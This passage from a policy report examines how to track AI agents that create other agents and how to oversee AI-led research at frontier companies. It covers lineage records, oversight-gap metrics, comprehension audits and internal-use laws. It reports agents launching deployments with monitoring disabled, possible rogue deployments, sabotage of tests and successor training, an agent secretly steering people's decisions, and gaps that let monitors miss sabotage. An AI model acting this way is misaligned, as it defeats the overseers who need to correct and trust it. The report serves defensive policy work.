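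Distillation is harder to detect from weights. If a student model starts from fresh weights and learns from a teacher's answers, Thakur and Khoury's test correctly finds no shared weights, even if the student imitates the teacher closely. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, teacher and student started from the same base model, so a weight test should find them related but wouldn't show that the teacher had taught the student to delete files. A lineage record made during training could name the teacher.

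### What cloud and tool providers can see

An agent that runs outside any organisation's platform still needs a computer, a model and usually some outside services. Each company that provides one of these sees part of what the agent does. A model host, which runs a model for customers, receives the prompts and produces the answers. A provider that only rents out machines normally sees the account, the hours of use and the amount of traffic. Chan and colleagues note that a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service, so an airline's booking site would see a ticket purchase but not the task behind it.

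The fraud-checking agent's model host could see its nightly calls, the cloud provider could see a scheduled program, and the vendor of the insurer's claims software could see claims going on hold. All three might attribute the activity to the claims agent, because the fraud-checking agent uses the claims agent's account. Someone would have to combine their records to recognise a separate system.

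In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want governments to link this kind of information. They suggest asking model hosts how much each industry uses their models, and asking application developers how much their products use tools. These totals could show that agents are spreading through the insurance industry, but they would not locate an unregistered agent at a particular insurer. They would probably also leave out open-weight models run on private hardware, because governments would have to collect that data from many small companies and individuals.

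#### The cost to privacy

Finding a particular agent requires more detailed data, and prompts often contain personal information. The insurer's agents send customers' medical reports and bank details to a model, and the customers never agreed to let a cloud company or regulator search this data. Stein and colleagues suggest that users could donate data voluntarily or that providers could anonymise it. Both suit research better than enforcement, because a company that wants to hide an agent won't volunteer its data, and anonymised records may not show who owns the agent.

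Usage data, like a public register, can expose a company's plans. Governments could promise to keep the data confidential, but Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality in other industries has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

#### The concentration of power

Chan and colleagues warn that companies that provide access to agents could gain substantial power as other institutions come to depend on them. A duty to monitor customers would increase that power. Some large cloud companies also sell their own models and agents, so they could learn what their competitors' customers are building. If a cloud company suspended an insurer's account over a false alarm, the insurer might be unable to pay any claims.

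Small hosts might struggle to afford the monitoring, and their customers could move to the largest providers. Stein and colleagues add that when the industry pays for its own monitoring, the quality can be low unless companies have the right incentives.

Cloud providers could take a less intrusive approach and alert only the account holder when a new scheduled program begins calling a model. The insurer already has a right to information about its own account, and an alert could have revealed the fraud-checking agent on its first night without giving a regulator access to customers' claims. Alerts would not help when the account holder is hiding the agent. An investigator would then need legal authority to obtain the provider's records, and the provider would need to have kept them.

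## AI companies whose agents help build the next models

At an AI company, an agent that trains a model is often doing what someone asked. A researcher might tell it to try 20 training methods, and the agent might divide the work among sub-agents, train 20 checkpoints and pass on the best one. The company knows it is building a model but may not know which agents shaped it, and perhaps no one outside the company knows the model exists.

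### Why this case differs from the insurer's

The insurer's classifier and the models trained in PostTrainBench were far less capable than the agents that trained them. But an AI company's next model may be more capable than any system that helped to build it. If this continued far enough, an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

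Limiting a child's permissions to those of its parent doesn't solve this problem, because a more capable model can do more with the same permissions. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and then restricted it to research environments with higher security, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers had been running experiments with Astra-class models for weeks by then, so OpenAI learned what restrictions the model needed only after internal work with it had begun.

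Internal deployment, the use of a system inside the company that developed it, often comes before public release and sometimes happens without one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that recent high-profile incidents involved models that the public could not yet use. Rules that apply only from public release would not yet have covered those models when the incidents happened.

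Outsiders also have fewer records to compare. The insurer can check its inventory against its model supplier's usage log, but an AI company supplies its own models, so no separate supplier has a log to check against.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, describes a possible "misalignment cycle". An agent with goals its developers did not intend could influence its successor's training, or sabotage the tests meant to catch the problem. The successor might then do the same to the next model. Experiments support one part of this cycle, showing that flaws can pass from a teacher model to its student.

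Unrecorded systems are a more immediate concern. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure that its agents had launched deployments with monitoring disabled. They also quote METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which judged in May 2026 that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments".

### How much of the research agents do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on the company's use of agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues' report of these figures, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August, and its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

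"Led" is used here in a specific sense taken from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The paper divides AI research into more than 60 tasks, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Its list is modeled on O*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI rates how far AI has automated each research task on a scale from 0 to 5.

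| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People; AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | People, with occasional help such as looking something up |
| 2 | Assists | Mostly people, who review everything; AI speeds up parts of the task |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes decisions and combines the parts |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
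| 5 | Autonomous | AI, with little or no human involvement |

The 26 per cent is therefore work at level 4. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic's have the further problem that Claude models rated Claude's own contribution. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Both models could make the same errors in estimating how much Claude contributes. A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is probably too large to be only a rating error, but the exact figure is less certain.

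OpenAI measures agents' working time. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work, or about 25 hours, for every day of human work. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. Pistillo and colleagues note that the ratio had reached 5.7 by November, when the company published a second *Research acceleration* report. An agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a researcher does, so the ratio doesn't show whether agents or researchers contribute more.

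Agents' abilities are uneven. Citing OpenAI's November figures, Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. It also said that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

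### How much people check

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity at these companies. For Anthropic, they infer this from two published figures. Its monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, which is one or two in every thousand. The weekly total must therefore be between 50 and 100 million transcripts. People review about 50 of them, so the share is

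50 / 50,000,000 = 0.0001 per cent

or less. OpenAI's figures from March imply between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent.

These percentages cover only dedicated safety review. They don't count researchers who read an agent's code or results during ordinary work, so they understate how much people see. Automated filtering also ranked the 50 transcripts as the most urgent. Reading 50 might therefore be enough if the filter works well, but the percentages don't measure how well it works, and with a poor filter even 5,000 might be too few.

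Anthropic has another monitor that can block an action before it happens. IT之家 reports that in August this monitor blocked over 20,000 agent decisions, about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion. But Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's assessment covers only its most-used internal platform. If an agent started another agent outside that platform, the new agent would not be counted in either the number of transcripts checked or the total.

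### The oversight gap

More checking may still be too little if agents produce work even faster. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, call the shortfall the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

They define oversight as people understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors in an agent's work.

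Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 code changes a week, of which 300 need careful human review, and staff review 250 of those, leaving 50 unreviewed. If the agents triple their output, 900 changes need review. Better tools might let staff review 600, more than twice as many as before, but the number left unreviewed would still grow to 300.

Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, can take over routine work so that researchers have more time for review, and may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. But a company may choose not to use all its capacity for oversight, because review takes time and money. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves. They propose 14 measures that cover both, along with the extent of automation and the pace of progress.

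| Metric | What it measures | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | How well AI does AI research tasks | Automation, progress |
| 2. Comparative trials | How AI, people and mixed teams perform on the same tasks | Automation, progress, need for oversight |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage that the company's checks catch | Capacity for oversight |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency and ability to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Need for oversight |
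| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for the same performance | Automation, progress |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how AI affects their work | Automation, progress, capacity |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a large training run | Automation, oversight needed and achieved |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including review | Automation, oversight achieved |
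| 9. Retrospectives | Share of AI-made work with defects, by level of oversight | The oversight gap |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research or hide misbehaviour | Need for oversight |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Automation, progress, capacity, oversight achieved |
| 12. Use of compute | Division of computing power among activities | Automation |
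| 13. Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Automation |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions AI may take with each level of human approval | Automation, need for oversight |

Some of these are much easier to collect than others. A company could compile a permission list fairly quickly, but a retrospective requires tagging AI-made work and tracing defects back to it months later. Staff surveys are easy to run but unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

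Of the 14 measures, the permission list is the most informative about created systems, because it could show whether an agent may start a training run or another agent without asking. But none of the measures records which agents helped make a particular model. A company could report all 14 and still need a lineage record to find every model that a faulty agent had worked on.

### Apollo's proposed transparency standard

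Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research to internal agents. They divide the handoff into doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions. They argue that the first part is nearly complete at the leading companies and that governments should therefore concentrate on review and decisions. They ask the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force to write a minimum reporting standard.

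#### Testing the reviewers

A company would add known flaws to its agents' work, as Reid and colleagues suggest for approval queues, and report the share that both the monitoring software and the human reviewers missed. American airport security already uses a similar test, in which software adds fake weapons to the X-ray images that screeners see. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring software this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the software flags. They warn that such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

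The company would also report how long it takes to stop a problem. In one OpenAI incident, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Faster detection would have helped little, because most of the delay came after a person had seen the warning.

Reviewers could also face a sudden backlog. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. A company would presumably move more staff to the task in an emergency, but it is unclear how many people with the right expertise it could find.

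#### What an overall percentage hides

Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is an average across the research it measured. Pistillo and colleagues object that an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task.

A company with ten research projects of ten tasks each would report the same 26 per cent whether the 26 tasks led by AI were spread evenly or concentrated in a few projects. If they were spread evenly, AI would lead two or three tasks in each project, and people would do much of the rest. But if AI led all ten tasks in two projects and six tasks elsewhere, those two projects could run from the initial idea to the final result with people only supervising and approving. If one of them were about how to train the next model, agents would already be leading the most important work.

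The standard would therefore require companies to report a level for each category of task and a warning flag for any line of research that AI leads throughout. They would also report how much computing power agents can use for experiments without approval, and whether agents have access to training runs and evaluations. An agent that chooses its own research questions but has no computing power to run experiments can do much less than one that can test its ideas immediately.

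#### Decisions reserved for people

Each company would list the decisions it won't delegate, such as approving a large training run, deploying a model internally or reducing the monitoring of agents. It would also report any case where an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but has not yet said which ones.

A person can sign off on a proposal without exercising their own judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured in 86 per cent of cases. They suggest giving managers some deliberately flawed proposals and reporting how many the managers reject.

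Outsiders would learn more from this standard than from the companies' current figures. Most of it concerns the research process, so it would apply before any public release. Like the metrics from Chan and colleagues, though, it doesn't require a list of the systems that agents have created.

### Auditing what staff understand

Level 4 on Epoch AI's scale still requires a person to approve the output, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that the definition doesn't require that person to understand it. They quote an Anthropic employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were not significantly more efficient on average.

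One proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, in which an independent auditor chooses a piece of the company's research, such as a new training method or dataset, and questions the people responsible for it. The researchers must answer without AI, much as students defend a thesis.

The auditor expects the team to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it. The team only needs to be familiar with the main findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does internally, since the field as a whole often can't. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone understands each important part.

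If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until the team corrects the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal. Bodkin and colleagues contrast this with automation metrics, which rarely come with a level at which a company must act.

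Auditing a sample is cheaper than auditing everything, and it can detect widespread problems. If staff don't understand 10 per cent of 1,000 pieces of research, an auditor who examines 20 at random has a chance of about

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

of choosing at least one of them. If only one piece in the 1,000 is a problem, the chance is 2 per cent. A single training run that an agent has sabotaged would probably escape.

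The sample also can't include a model that an agent trained without telling anyone. And a team could pass the audit even if its model had inherited a flaw, because the audit includes few questions about what causes a model's behaviour.

### What the law requires on internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law requires a separate report on each new model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others.

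New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors might then be able to check whether a company's internal practice matches its published framework.

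The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report describes how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This comes close to a lineage record, but each report covers the model that did the work, not the models it worked on. The AI Office could therefore learn that a model had helped build others, but it couldn't look up a new model and find every agent that had contributed to it.

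None of these four sets of rules appears to require that second kind of record. Pistillo and colleagues conclude more broadly that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require specific information about handoff. A company could probably comply with all four and still have no list of the agents that wrote a model's training code, generated its training data, graded its answers or ran its safety tests. California may go further, because its Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels.

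A rule requiring these companies to keep records would have to apply from a model's first internal use. A company would not need to list 30,000 agents separately, because the new model's entry could link to a class entry for each kind of agent that worked on it. If the company later found a flaw in the agent version that graded answers, it could identify every model trained using those grades.

Such a rule should also cover every model a company uses, including the less capable ones. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2 per cent the following week. According to OpenAI, other models took up about 85 per cent of the difference. Researchers had good reasons to keep the processors busy, but if a rule had required records only for the most capable model, much of the work would have gone unrecorded.

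### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can't check a company's published figures against its logs. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let independent assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic planned to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, so the evaluators could verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor its metrics.

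In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo and the other organisations that do this work therefore stand to gain from Apollo's recommendation that independent assessors should examine companies' reports.

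The results so far show both the value and the limits of access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) freely states METR's main conclusions about risk. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and internal AI systems were probably contributing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

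METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are even though they can't judge the hidden evidence. Changes to an assessment's scope are harder to protect against. Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped partway through the assessment.

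An embedded assessor could test a lineage record as no outsider can. The assessor would pick a model in internal use, ask the company which agents helped build it, and compare the answer with the training logs. The assessor could also start from the computing bill and look for training runs that no record explains.

### Secrecy, security and misleading numbers

A detailed lineage record would reveal a company's plans and which data and training methods worked. Publishing one would help competitors catch up and might speed up the race that worries many supporters of disclosure.

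Publishing details about monitoring also creates a security problem. If a company disclosed which kinds of sabotage its reviewers usually miss, an attacker or an agent with access to the report could choose one of them. Chan and colleagues regard overall detection rates as less sensitive than a breakdown by method of attack. The public could still learn from an overall rate whether the reviewers catch nine flaws in ten or one in ten.

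Published numbers can also mislead. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publicise strong results and perhaps omit weak ones. A company that wants to impress investors might exaggerate how much research its agents lead, while one that fears regulation might understate it, and "lead" can be defined to support either claim. Deadlines for reviewing flags could encourage a company to set its monitoring software to flag less, or to let another agent close the cases. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies separately report flags that agents resolve without a person.

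OpenAI supports a legal requirement for companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement while protecting security and proprietary information. One benefit would be common definitions. Anthropic currently reports the share of work that AI leads, while OpenAI reports agent-workdays, and the two figures can't be converted into each other.

Confidential reporting to government is a middle course. California's internal-use summaries already go to a state office, and Pistillo and colleagues want companies to be able to report on handoff directly to the authorities. Chan and colleagues consider four of their metrics especially suitable for confidential reporting: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the use of compute and the capital share of spending. An official who knew that agents at one company could start large training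 runs without approval could question the company about it, but a published average across companies would hide that detail.

This arrangement reduces public scrutiny. A government might lack the expertise to understand the reports, or might prefer not to slow a company it wants to succeed. Independent assessors could help with the lack of expertise by checking the reports before officials rely on them.

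Chan and colleagues suggest that governments publish totals for the whole industry to inform the public. Totals hide individual figures better when many companies report. If only two reported their spending on internal agents, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Less sensitive facts, such as which decisions a company reserves for people and whether AI leads any line of research from start to finish, could be published for each company, because they reveal little about how to build a better model.
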